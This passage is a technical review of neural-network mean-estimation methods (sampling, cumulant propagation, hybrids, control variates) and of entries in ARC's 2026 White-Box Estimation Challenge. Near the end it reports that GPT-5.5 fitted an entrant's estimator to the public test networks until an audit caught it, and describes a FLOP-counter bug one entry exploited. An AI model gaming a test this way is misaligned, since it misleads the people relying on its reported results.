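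So no lattice, Sobol sequence or optimized set of points of this size can improve noticeably on the Kerdock rule, on average over wide random networks. The bound does not cover larger sets, negative weights, or rules that depend on the network. Heraty tried adding a few optimized lines and found no use for negative weights, but the search was small.

Rules that depend on the network could gain much more, if someone finds a way to construct them. Using the true answers, Team Puffi picked 38 bases per network that had about a quarter of the usual error. Another entrant, andrei_bulzan, used the answers to reweight the 129 bases separately for each network, which cut the error on outputs held out from the fit by a factor of about 5.5. Without the answers, andrei_bulzan's weights, derived from an analytic estimate, removed only about 1% of the error, and none of the selection rules Team Puffi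 tried carried over reliably to the final layer.

### Making each run cheaper

Since the comparison is per FLOP, using less compute per run helps as much as getting more information from it. The Kerdock rule saves a little compute, but only in the first of 32 layers. Up to sign changes, 128 of its bases consist of Walsh vectors, regular patterns of plus and minus signs. To multiply four numbers by all four Walsh vectors of that length, one takes sums and differences of pairs, then sums and differences of the results. For 256 numbers, eight such rounds take 2,048 additions and subtractions, compared with 65,536 multiplications the ordinary way.

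Sampling can also use less compute in the deeper layers, because many of their neurons are almost always off. ely2sh's method first runs 1,024 pilot inputs through the whole network. The main run then skips every neuron that fired at most once in the pilot. This cut compute by 8.3% and changed the squared error by only 0.07%.

Leaving out more neurons quickly increases the error. On ten networks, ely2sh raised the threshold from 1 firing to 16, which reduced the average number of neurons kept per layer from 215 to 199 but doubled the squared error. At 64 firings, 184 neurons remained and the error was more than 50 times as large. Neurons that rarely fire can still contribute substantially to the average.

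Team Puffi replaced each omitted neuron with its average from a pilot, so the next layer still received its average contribution. The team also sorted the remaining neurons from most to least active. Each input's list of activations then tends to end in a run of zeros, and skipping these saves multiplications without changing the result. Some neurons in the last layer are almost always on, and for these the team used the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). The average of z follows from the previous layer's averages, so the team only had to estimate the small second term from the pilot.

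Faster matrix multiplication saves the most compute. A sampler stacks its inputs into one large matrix and multiplies it by the weights. Multiplying two matrices that are each split into four blocks ordinarily takes eight block products, but the Strassen–Winograd method takes only seven, plus some extra additions. Applying the same method to each block product, for five levels in total, replaces 8⁵ = 32,768 products with 7⁵ = 16,807. In skye_nygaard's tests this reduced total compute by 35%, equivalent to a gain of 1.54, while the squared error stayed at 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

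Plain sampling shares this last gain with the Kerdock rule, because independent inputs pass through the same matrices. Covariance propagation also consists mostly of large matrix products, so the gain does not clearly favor sampling over calculation.

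## Can calculation and sampling be combined?

A calculated estimate has the same error every time, while a sampled estimate's error is mostly random and shrinks with more runs. Because the two errors have different causes, combining the estimates can give a more accurate result than either alone.

### Averaging the two estimates

The simplest hybrid is a weighted average, with weight w on the calculated estimate and 1 − w on the sampled one. Let A and B be their mean squared errors, and let C be the average product of their errors. The squared error of the blend is

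w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C,

which is smallest at

w = (B − C)/(A + B − 2C).

If the errors are uncorrelated, C is zero and the smallest possible squared error is AB/(A + B). The best blend of N runs and a calculation as accurate as N₀ runs is therefore as accurate as N + N₀ runs.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) tests a blend of covariance propagation (weight 0.75) and sampling (weight 0.25) on 100 contest networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. The sampler uses 4,038 runs, with opposite pairs and whitening.

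| Estimate | Squared error | Share of the compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4% |
| Sampling | 10.74 × 10⁻⁶ | About 7% |
| Blend | 3.04 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3% |

The blend's error is 24.85% lower than that of covariance propagation. The errors of covariance propagation and the sampled estimate have a correlation of 0.038, which makes C about 0.25 × 10⁻⁶ and the best weight 0.734. The entrant chose 0.75 before measuring any of this, and the difference raised the error by 0.1%. Covariance propagation was as accurate as sampling with about 10,700 runs, and the blend was as accurate as about 14,200. If the correlation had been 0.61 or more, adding the sampled estimate would not have helped.

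There is a simple reason to expect the low correlation, although the write-up treats its cause as untested. For a given network, the calculation's error is constant and an unbiased sampler's error averages to zero over possible samples, so the product of the two errors also averages to zero. Whitening adds a slight bias, and the measurement used only one set of random inputs, so a correlation of 0.038 isn't surprising.

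The blend uses four times as much compute as covariance propagation, but the contest doesn't penalize compute below 10% of the budget. Sampling alone, using the same 9.3% of the budget as the blend, would have had an error of about 8.0 × 10⁻⁶, or 2.6 times the blend's. Covariance propagation alone has about one-eighth the error of sampling when both use the smaller amount of compute it needs, but it can't use the rest of the unpenalized compute.

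Blending helps less in networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. In *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation*, the squared error of calculation at that size is about five times that of sampling. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the calculation is one sixth, and the blend's squared error is only 17% below that of sampling. To choose its weights without knowing the true answers, the entry estimates the calculation's squared error by subtracting the sampling variance from the average squared difference between the two estimates.

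### Control variates

A blend uses the calculation's final answer, which has accumulated errors from every layer. A control variate instead uses the average of some other quantity that is easier to calculate. Suppose each run produces an output Y and a second quantity H, the control, whose true average h is known. If Ȳ and H̄ are the averages over the sample, the corrected estimate is

Ȳ − β(H̄ − h).

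When Y and H tend to rise together and H̄ comes out above h, Ȳ is probably too high as well, so the formula lowers it. The variance over N runs is

(Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, H) + β² Var(H))/N,

and the best coefficient β is Cov(Y, H)/Var(H). This is the slope of a regression of Y on H. *Control variates for variance-reduced ratio of means estimators* (2025) traces the method to a 1965 text by Hammersley, which calls it a "regression estimator". If Y and H have correlation ρ, the correction leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance.

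For example, let Y be the ReLU of a standard Gaussian z, and use z as the control, since its average is known to be exactly 0. The best β is 0.5, which reduces the variance from 0.341 to 0.091, a factor of 3.75.

If h is only an estimate, with error δ, the correction adds βδ to the result. This adds β²δ² to the squared error, and the best coefficient becomes

β = Cov(Y, H)/(Var(H) + Nδ²).

With δ = 0.1 in the ReLU example, the gain falls from 1.58 at 100 runs to 1.007 at 10,000. The sampling error shrinks as the number of runs N grows but δ does not, so the best correction gets smaller. A blend is the special case in which the control is the output itself.

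### A control inside the network

In a deep network, the activations of a middle layer are a convenient control because every run already computes them and propagation estimates their averages. All the neurons in the layer can be used as controls at once, with a matrix of coefficients replacing β.

A later layer predicts the output better, but its calculated averages are less accurate. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* reports a gain of only about 1.2 for a control at layer 1, where the averages are exact, and 2.39 for one around layers 5 to 8. A control at the next-to-last layer would gain a factor of about 110 if its true averages were available, but with calculated averages it does worse than plain sampling. The entrant at first dismissed the idea after testing only layers 1 and 30.

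Liston, in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, separated the two effects by comparing calculated averages with nearly exact ones on 30 networks. The table shows how much each control reduced the squared error:

| Control layer | With calculated averages | With nearly exact averages |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7% | 19% |
| 18 | 4% | 30% |
| 24 | 2% | 45% |

These gains are smaller than a factor of 2.39 partly because Liston's sampler already used whitening, opposite pairs and the exact first-layer averages. The deeper layers contain more useful information, but errors in their calculated averages prevent the estimator from using it.

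Liston therefore trained a small recurrent network, with 51,842 parameters, to predict the error in the calculated averages. The training targets came from 320,000 runs on each of several thousand random networks. The estimator adds the predicted correction to the calculated averages at layer 22 and subtracts the corrected averages from the sampled ones. It then carries the difference through the remaining layers and subtracts 60% of the result from the output. On 20 networks with 30,000 runs each, the trained correction reduced the squared error by 17.2% compared with the best result without it.

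The trained correction also weakens the control. Five of the correction's inputs come from the same runs whose error the control is meant to detect, so the correction partly follows their random fluctuations. On 48 networks, the control could explain 66.9% of the output's sampling noise before the correction and only 42.5% after it. Using the average correction over eight independent batches would have lowered the squared error by another 22.6%, but an estimator that runs only one batch can't compute that average.

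Team Puffi placed its control earlier, at layer 9. Its calculation combines low-order cumulants with 90 coefficients fitted on other networks, and has about half the squared error of factorized K = 3 at that layer. The estimator then uses a regression on 18,432 of the runs to predict how a deviation at layer 9 affects the output, and subtracts 75% of the predicted effect.

This lowered the average squared error by 17.6%, with a 95% interval from 7.8% to 26.3%. The team had already used these 50 networks during development, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. Achieving the same reduction through sampling alone would take about 21% more runs. The largest step in the regression takes about 1.2 billion multiplications, or around 1% of the entry's total compute, so the control probably saves more compute than it uses.

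A control can still make an individual estimate worse, as it did on 16 of the 50 networks. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* predicts that hybrids will be more robust than either component because bias and variance cause different kinds of failure, but doesn't test this. A simple safeguard is to limit each correction to a few standard errors of the sampled estimate. In *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation*, this improved the result on the worst public network by 14% and left the average unchanged.

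### When the sample is already well chosen

Control variates can be combined with a better sampler, but the two gains don't simply multiply. The statisticians Lemieux and Owen call combining them with quasi-Monte Carlo an obvious idea that is easy to implement. In *A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results*, a linear control gained a factor of 1.42 with independent inputs and only 1.04 with Sobol points. Sobol points are evenly spread, so they already remove much of the error from simple, smooth variation in the output, which is the same kind of error a linear control removes.

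The complete Kerdock rule is exact up to degree 5, so any control that is a polynomial of degree 5 or lower in the input direction has H̄ equal to h. The correction is then zero for every network. jamesrahenry reports that Kellen Heraty, who proved this, also tried 128 controls of degree 6. They explained only 0.24% of the error, even with coefficients fitted to the true answers, and added about 4% to the compute.

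The theorem doesn't cover controls built from a middle layer, whose activations contain components of much higher degree. Team Puffi's 17.6% reduction came on top of the complete Kerdock rule. evaaaz, whose contest entry used a lattice of evenly spaced points, found no control that beat plain quasi-Monte Carlo in deep networks, but had not tried middle-layer activations.

A middle-layer control can also reduce the benefit of a better sampler. In *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation*, lattices improved on independent inputs by a factor of 1.5 to 2.0 without the control. With the control, the best lattice lowered the error by only 2.4%, which was not statistically significant.

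### Nudging the sample points

Calculation can also adjust the sample itself. jamesrahenry describes an entry by andrei_bulzan that sends the complete Kerdock rule through the network and adjusts the activations along the way:

- **Layer 1:** It shifts and rescales each neuron's values so that their mean and spread match the exact ones.
- **Layer 2:** It closes 8.75% of the gap between the sampled and calculated means, and 11.25% of the gap in spread.
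- **Layer 4:** It corrects the shape of each neuron's distribution.
- **Last layer:** It moves the mean of the sums entering the ReLU 1.9% of the way toward a calculated value. Shifting the sums before the ReLU can change whether it clips a particular run.

If a neuron in layer 2 has a sampled mean of 0.60 and a calculated mean of 0.64, the adjustment raises the mean by 0.0035. The adjustments after layer 1 are small because the calculated targets are only approximate, while the sampled moments come from 66,048 runs. The blend formula would give the calculation a weight of 1.9% if its squared error were about 50 times the sample's.

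The last-layer adjustment, together with a fixed rescaling of the outputs, reduced the squared error by 1.4%. The whole system has 2.85 times less error than a sampler with ordinary orthonormal bases, but that figure includes the gain from the Kerdock rule, so it doesn't show how much the earlier adjustments contribute. Moving the points can also increase the error. In ely2sh's tests, summarized by jamesrahenry, forcing the sample's covariance to match a target made the squared error 2.65 times larger.

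*A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes a related hybrid. It samples the first 31 layers, adjusts the sampled moments toward calculated ones, and then replaces the last ReLU with the Gaussian formula, corrected for the sample's skewness and fourth cumulant.

### Why the calculation matters less at larger budgets

Blending sampling with a calculation as accurate as N₀ runs always adds the equivalent of N₀ runs, however many the sampler already has. On the 32-layer networks, Pepper's version of covariance propagation is about as accurate as 690 runs, which is a large addition to 1,000 runs but only about 1% of 65,000. When trim_qewas refitted a hybrid for 64 times the contest's budget, the best weight on the calculation was zero, according to jamesrahenry.

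Liston's test of the layer-22 control shows the same decline. Each entry gives the lowest squared error, in units of 10⁻⁷, among the few control strengths tested, with the best strength in brackets:

| Runs | No control | Calculated averages | With the trained correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5.96 | 5.48 (0.10) | 4.54 (0.55) |
| 60,000 | 3.18 | 3.18 (0) | 2.57 (0.40) |

At 60,000 runs, the corrected averages still help but the uncorrected ones no longer do. The best strength for the corrected averages is now lower, and may be below 0.40, the smallest tested.

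If the strength stays fixed as the number of runs grows, the control's bias limits how low the error can go. *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier*, a summary of the entry that used layers 5 to 8, puts that entry's limit at about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Competing entries had total errors of 1.6 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, which this hybrid could not reach with any number of runs.

Liston also derives the number of runs that minimizes squared error times compute for a hybrid with a fixed bias. If the calculation takes as much compute as F runs, and the bias is as large as the typical sampling error of M runs, the best number is √(FM), which is 5,000 runs when F = 500 and M = 50,000. With fewer runs, the calculation takes up too large a share of the compute, while extra runs add compute without reducing the bias.

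Exact calculations don't have this problem. jamesrahenry describes a sampler that uses calculation only at the first layer, where the Gaussian formulas are exact. Its error fell at roughly the ordinary Monte Carlo rate between about 4,000 and 32,000 runs, with no sign of a floor.

### Does a hybrid count as mechanistic?

These hybrids are not mechanistic by ARC's informal definition, because they treat the sampled runs as representative of untested inputs. Replacing random inputs with fixed Kerdock points doesn't change this. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* makes the same distinction, calling the team's sampling-free SSC entry mechanistic and presenting the hybrid separately as an entry for score.

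The contest is less strict. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* quotes the prize guidelines, which favor mechanistic insight but still welcome clever sampling methods based on an interesting structural observation. ARC also says that people should ultimately use whichever methods perform best.

A successful control is evidence about the calculation as well as the sampler. Team Puffi's control subtracts 75% of the predicted effect and still helps, which suggests that its calculated averages at layer 9 are about as accurate as those from 66,048 well-chosen runs. This doesn't show that calculation could replace sampling through all 32 layers. Both Team Puffi and Liston fitted their corrections to sampled averages from other random networks, so part of their success depends on the new networks being similar to those.

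A more basic limitation is that a control with a fitted coefficient doesn't improve on plain sampling when the event never occurs in the sample. Every sampled output is then zero, so regressing the outputs on the control gives a coefficient of zero, and the corrected estimate is also zero. A blend of the calculated and sampled estimates would at least keep part of the calculated probability.

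## Which methods did best in the open contest?

ARC's 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge compared samplers, calculations and hybrids on the same networks and compute budget. Samplers and hybrids led on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. After the organizers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, an entry based on cumulant propagation scored about 200 times better than plain sampling.

### The rules and what they reward

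Entrants submitted programs, not predictions. Each program received a network's weights and returned the average activation of every neuron, but only the last layer counted toward the ranking. A library called flopscope counted the operations. There were three rounds:

| Round | Hidden layers × width | FLOP budget per network | Plain runs the budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 8 × 256 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 65,000 |
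| Phase 1 | 32 × 256 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 16 × 1,024 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 65,500 |

One run of a Phase 1 network takes 32 × 2 × 256², or about 4.2 million FLOPs, so 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs is enough for about 65,000 runs. This count treats a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as flopscope did in both prize phases. AIcrowd's *FLOP counting model* treats them as one, but that convention seems to belong to an earlier version, when AIcrowd also listed a warm-up budget half as large.

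An entry's score on a network is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, and lower is better. Any share below 10% counts as 10%. Without this floor, a program that computed nothing would get a perfect score of zero. (AIcrowd's overview page puts the floor at 50%, but the scores in both prize phases fit 10%.)

Above the floor, plain sampling gets the same score however many inputs it uses, because doubling the inputs halves the error and doubles the share. That score is the output variance divided by 65,000, or about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ in Phase 1. The grader's sampling comparison averaged 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

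The floor penalizes calculations that use very little compute. Suppose a calculation is as accurate as M plain runs and takes as much compute as F runs. Its score is F/M times that of sampling, or 6,500/M if F is below 6,500. Pepper's version of covariance propagation is as accurate as 690 runs, and it narrowly beats sampling on the Phase 1 networks when scored on the compute it actually uses. The contest's rule instead counts it as using 6,500 runs, which makes its score nine times worse than sampling's.

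The rules also penalize failure heavily. If a program exceeds the budget or crashes on one network, the grader replaces its answer with zeros. Zeros have a squared error of about 0.96 on a Phase 1 network, so one failure among the 50 public networks adds about 0.02 to an average that is otherwise around 10⁻⁷. One entrant, pranay212, cut a set of 65,536 input pairs to 56,000 to reduce this risk, although jamesrahenry reports that the full set was more accurate.

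### Phase 1: 32 layers of 256 neurons

When ARC announced the contest, it allowed any method but "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The published Phase 1 entries went the other way. These are some of the main ones, with errors and scores in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Entrant | Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ednacob | Unpublished | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Team Puffi | Kerdock rule with a control at layer 9 | 1.89 | 0.91 |
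| Kellen Heraty | Kerdock rule, skipping inactive neurons | 2.09 | 0.97 |
| ely2sh | 128 Kerdock bases | 2.30 | 1.08 |
| andrei_bulzan | Kerdock rule with adjusted activations | 2.21 | 1.14 |
| pranay212 | Points from a different error-correcting code | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| Liston | Sampling with a control at layer 22 | 12.2 | 1.33 |
| Grader's comparison | Plain sampling | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| Henry | Covariance propagation with fitted corrections | 58.9 | 9.97 |
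| Team Puffi | SSC, without samples | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Pepper | Learned propagator, without samples | 150 | 19.5 |

Every documented entry that beat plain sampling by a wide margin ran the network on many inputs. Among the methods in the table that don't use samples, Henry's propagator came closest to plain sampling but was still about 50% worse. The *Phase 1 write-up* gives its score as 9.97 × 10⁻⁷. jamesrahenry estimates that methods that carry only means and covariances can't score below 8.6 to 9.3 × 10⁻⁷.

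The published entries are a self-selected group, because a prize based on score gives entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. About ten entries scored better than Team Puffi's, and none of them had a published method by mid-August. The organizers receive the source code of every entry, and they write in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

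This shows that sampling was easier to improve than propagation at this size. It doesn't refute ARC's prediction, which was about the best possible algorithms, not the best ones contestants would find in two months.

### The unexplained scores at the top

Two entries originally had far better scores than the rest, at 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Since the multiplier is never below 0.1, the lower score implies a squared error of at most 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Plain sampling would need over 40 million runs to match that, more than 600 times the budget. Both entries disappeared from the public ranking when the organizers rescored Phase 1 in August, and jamesrahenry found no public explanation of how either entry worked. One of the entrants reappeared in 32nd place with an ordinary score of 1.34 × 10⁻⁷.

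That left ednacob in first place. The entry used about half the budget and was as accurate as 1.1 million plain runs, so it was about 35 times as efficient as sampling. As of 18 August, ednacob had not published a method.

Heraty's bound rules out one candidate, any fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with nonnegative weights, at least for typical wide networks. A corrected form of covariance propagation is also unlikely. trim_qewas gave an estimator the exact means and covariances at every layer, and it still scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, three times worse than ednacob's.

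jamesrahenry suspects that ednacob found a way to weight the Kerdock directions differently for each network. The entry's error was 5.2 times below that of typical Kerdock entries, and andrei_bulzan had gained a factor of about 5.5 by choosing such weights with the help of the true answers. One similar ratio is thin evidence, though. A hybrid with an unusually accurate calculation could presumably produce the same figure.

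### Phase 2: 16 layers of 1,024 neurons

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower to make cumulant propagation more competitive. How covariance propagation compares with sampling depends mainly on L²/n, which this change reduced from 4 to 1/4. Phase 2 is therefore a good test of the crossover map, but a poor test of ARC's general prediction because the organizers chose a shape that suited propagation.

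The change also weakened the best sampler. In 1,024 dimensions, the complete Kerdock set has 513 bases and about a million directions, but the budget covers only about 65,500 ordinary runs.

Covariance propagation, which ARC supplied as an example, now scored three times better than plain sampling, even though the scoring rule's minimum for compute counted it as using four times what it actually used. The blend in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* lowered that score by a quarter, to 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ (lower is better). By September, the leading scores were about a hundredth of the blend's.

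The best-documented of these later entries belongs to a one-person team, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*. It ranked tenth of 139 on 10 September and uses no samples. It starts from ARC's factorized K = 3 method, which would take 3.7 times the budget at this size, so most of the work went into making the method cheaper. The table gives squared errors and scores in units of 10⁻⁸:

| Version | Squared error | Share of budget | Score |
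|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 393 | 2.4%, charged as 10% | 39.3 |
| Factorized K = 3, rearranged | 4.46 | 50% | 2.22 |
| With approximate fourth-order terms | 2.26 | 49% | 1.11 |
| With a further correction and a cheaper last layer | 2.08 | 48% | 0.995 |
| With older cumulants compressed | 2.15 | 37% | 0.79 |
| With faster matrix multiplication | 2.13 | 25% | 0.54 |

Plain sampling scores about 120 in these units, so the final version is roughly 220 times better. Part of that gain comes from Strassen–Winograd multiplication, which a sampler could use too. The version just before it, which slightly refined the fourth-order terms, scored 0.78, still about 150 times better than plain sampling.

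### How the third-order method fitted the budget

The factorized method adds a set of third-order cumulants at every ReLU layer, so by the last layer of a 16-layer network it has 15 sets, one from each earlier layer. These sets account for 95% of 504aldo's compute.

The next ReLU uses only two parts of this information, the third cumulant of each neuron, κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zᵢ), and the n-by-n matrix of values κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ). An algebraic rearrangement let 504aldo compute that matrix with four large matrix products per set and layer instead of about seven, without changing the result. The matrix has to be accurate to about 2%. By a fitted rule, an error of 2.2% adds 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the final squared error, or about a tenth of the total.

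Dropping the oldest sets would save the most compute, but it raised the error at least sixfold. These sets can be compressed instead, because repeated multiplication by the weights and the ReLU gates concentrates them in fewer directions. Four layers after a set appears, 384 of the 1,024 directions are enough, and after seven layers 224 are enough. Keeping only 256 after four layers raised the error by 22%.

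After the switch to third-order cumulants, the largest gain in accuracy came from fourth-order information. ARC's augmented version tracks this information in an n-by-n matrix, which took more compute than 504aldo could use. Apart from its diagonal, the matrix was nearly proportional to the covariance matrix, with one constant per layer. Substituting the scaled covariances took almost no compute and cut the squared error from 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. Tracking the full matrix would have given 2.04 × 10⁻⁸.

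Another entrant challenged this finding in the forum after measuring the relationship in a different estimator, where the covariances explained 99.8% of the variation in a fourth-order matrix at layer 1 but only 4.5% at layer 15. 504aldo replied that they had measured different matrices, and admitted mixing up figures from before and after the ReLU. The measured drop in error supports the shortcut regardless of which matrix is used, and Team Puffi's SSC had already rebuilt fourth-order cumulants partly from covariances. But nobody has derived why the proportionality should hold.

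The estimator also depends on fitted constants, including 16 proportionality factors from eight public networks. They don't need to be precise, since lowering all of them by 10% changed the error by 0.2% and raising them by 10% changed it by 2.3%.

### Who was ahead, and with what?

On 10 September, marius_binner led with a squared error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ at 15.8% of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Team Puffi, suliman_tadros and J2W were also near the top and used between 14.9% and 16.4% of the budget. None of these four had published a Phase 2 method, and 504aldo did not know how their methods worked.

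Their methods are very probably pure calculations, or nearly so. A pure sampler would need to beat plain sampling by a factor of over 400 to reach first place, but the best documented Phase 1 entry achieved a factor of about 7. Adding samples to a calculation doesn't look promising at this accuracy. 504aldo estimated that a control variate would need to reduce the sampling variance by a factor of 33 to 300 to be worthwhile, and the best one available reduced it by a factor of 1.5.

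The leaders' methods also seem to include something that 504aldo's lacks. They use almost exactly the compute that 504aldo's estimator would use without the older cumulants, yet their errors are no larger. marius_binner's error is below the 1.94 × 10⁻⁸ that 504aldo considers the limit for third-order cumulants with the fourth-order shortcut.

Propagation therefore overtook sampling in Phase 2, but the September ranking wasn't final. Submissions stayed open until 17 October, and the prizes depend on a private test in which the grader runs one chosen entry per team on new networks. A contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd also planned a workshop at NeurIPS on 11 and 12 December, and a report in which the organizers would classify the submitted methods.

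Scores on new networks may differ from the public scores. According to jamesrahenry, Pepper compared the 50 networks behind the Phase 1 public ranking with the full set of 1,000 and found that the 50 were unusually easy. Only 0.19% of random selections had an average error as low, and the hard networks missing from the public set accounted for about 36% of the error in the full set.

### Could entrants exploit the FLOP count?

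ARC warned from the start that its counter was "definitely hackable", for example by changing counts held in memory, and made entrants responsible for not hacking it. At least one real loophole turned up by accident. For certain operations on arrays with more than 52 dimensions, flopscope counted the multiplications but not the additions, which roughly doubled the number of runs an entrant could fit within the compute limit. Liston disclosed that an entry scoring 8.62 × 10⁻⁸, then in 11th place, had used this bug, and didn't select it for the prizes. A separate audit by the entrant qi_zhang5 found no counting errors, but covered only ordinary operations.

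Phase 1 also allowed computation outside flopscope and counted it as compute based on its running time, so programming details mattered a great deal. In andrei_bulzan's entry, this outside work took 0.17 seconds per network, which was 0.4% of the running time but 12% of the compute counted. Phase 2 banned outside computation. Programs could still spend up to 0.4 seconds per network on bookkeeping, but using compiled code, other numerical libraries or parallel threads was grounds for disqualification.

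The organizers confirmed on 11 September that entrants could still use the Strassen–Winograd method of fast matrix multiplication, to any depth. This method and related programming work cut 504aldo's score by 31% without changing the estimator's mathematics. An entrant who had adopted 504aldo's published code then reduced the smallest block size from 32 to 8, which lowered the score by another 3.5% and moved the entrant up fourteen places.

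Such small differences moved entrants many places because many of them were running the same program, so rank in that part of the table is a weak indicator of an idea's quality. One forum member counted 13 exact copies of 504aldo's code under other accounts. A score of 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ earned tenth place on 10 September, but the entrant with the smaller blocks later reported being around 80th with 5.23 × 10⁻⁹.

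ARC has a separate prize for ideas, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* give less weight to fine-tuned constants, careful performance optimization and opaque code written by language models.

### The part language models played

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked, partly to see whether the models could make progress on a research problem with a clear numerical target. Many did. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator and test scripts, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. For Henry's entry, the model also proposed experiments and drafted the documents. andrei_bulzan reported using billions of tokens without editing any code by hand, and Pepper listed Claude Opus 5 as an author.

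The language models could evidently do much of the work on a difficult estimator. They also made it easier to test ideas and record the failures. For example, 504aldo listed 25 failed approaches, and trim_qewas ruled out 54 families of methods. But one entrant, violeta, reported that GPT-5.5 had fitted an estimator to the public test networks. A second language model found this in an audit, and violeta then banned GPT-5.5 from generating its own test cases.

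Heavy use of the same few models makes agreement between teams weaker evidence that a method is good. Four teams built the complete Kerdock rule in Phase 1, but andrei_bulzan thinks the models may have steered entrants toward similar constructions. The Kerdock rule also has proofs showing that no fixed rule of its size can do much better. There is no such proof that no low-compute method can replace the older third-order cumulants, and the leaders' compute in September suggests that one can.

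## Do the methods work on trained networks?

The error analysis of cumulant propagation assumes independent random weights, but training makes the weights depend on one another. Few studies have tested methods that calculate estimates from the weights of trained networks, and even fewer have compared these methods with sampling at equal compute. The largest trained network on which such a method has clearly outperformed sampling at equal compute seems to have only ten parameters.

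### Recurrent networks with 10 to 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, that learned simple algorithmic tasks. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and keep a hidden state h, a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Each input x changes the state to

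ReLU(Ah + bx),

where A is a d-by-d matrix and b is a list of d weights. After the last input, another matrix turns h into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. Since A and b are the same at every step, a network that reads ten numbers resembles a ten-layer MLP that reuses its weights.

The quantity to estimate is the network's accuracy on lists of independent standard Gaussian numbers.

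| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Not competitive with sampling |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network for this task by hand, which shows how the trained one works. After reading x₀, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After reading x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. The smaller number therefore always gets the higher score.

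The trained 10-parameter network does almost the same thing. ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the difference between the two scores is a linear function, a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. In four regions, checking which coefficient is larger proves that the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network changes its answer is slightly off the correct line, x₀ = x₁. The network is wrong on the inputs between the two lines, which make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the total, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate.

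This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. (Guessing 100% would also be within 1 in 13,000 of the truth, but it would give no idea of the error rate.)

ARC also applies a stricter test, which it calls surprise accounting. The test counts, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. Here ARC had to check the signs of ten parameters and the sizes of four, for 14 bits, and compare coefficients in four regions, for 4 bits. The close agreement in the two remaining regions adds 11 bits per region, for a total of 40. ARC considers an explanation complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into finding the weights. It thinks 40 bits is plausible for this network.

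Checking every region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks and produced two estimates that take different amounts of compute. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy versions of the network.

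The 432-parameter network has far too many regions for this approach. ARC looked instead for groups of neurons that compute something recognizable. One pair, u and v, follows approximately this rule at each step:

new u = ReLU(u + v),

new v = ReLU(x − (u + v)).

The sum u + v is then the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the pair (u, v) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2), and the sums are 3, 3 and 5. Three more neurons each compute a similar maximum minus the latest input. In two of them, the maximum leaves out one of the recent inputs. ARC extended this idea to design a 22-neuron network that gets 99% of lists right.

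But this did not produce a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the network's neurons to those of its own design. It also had no way to track the errors from its approximations. Sampling is hard to beat here because one run takes only about 5,800 FLOPs. Ten thousand runs take 58 million FLOPs and give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has posed matching sampling's performance as an open challenge, and would consider a solution "a major research breakthrough".

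Even the two successes depended on people studying each network's weights and working out the argument. ARC regards this kind of analysis as a warm-up and wants an algorithm that could do it automatically. Cumulant propagation is such an algorithm, but these results don't test it.

### Means and variances in image classifiers

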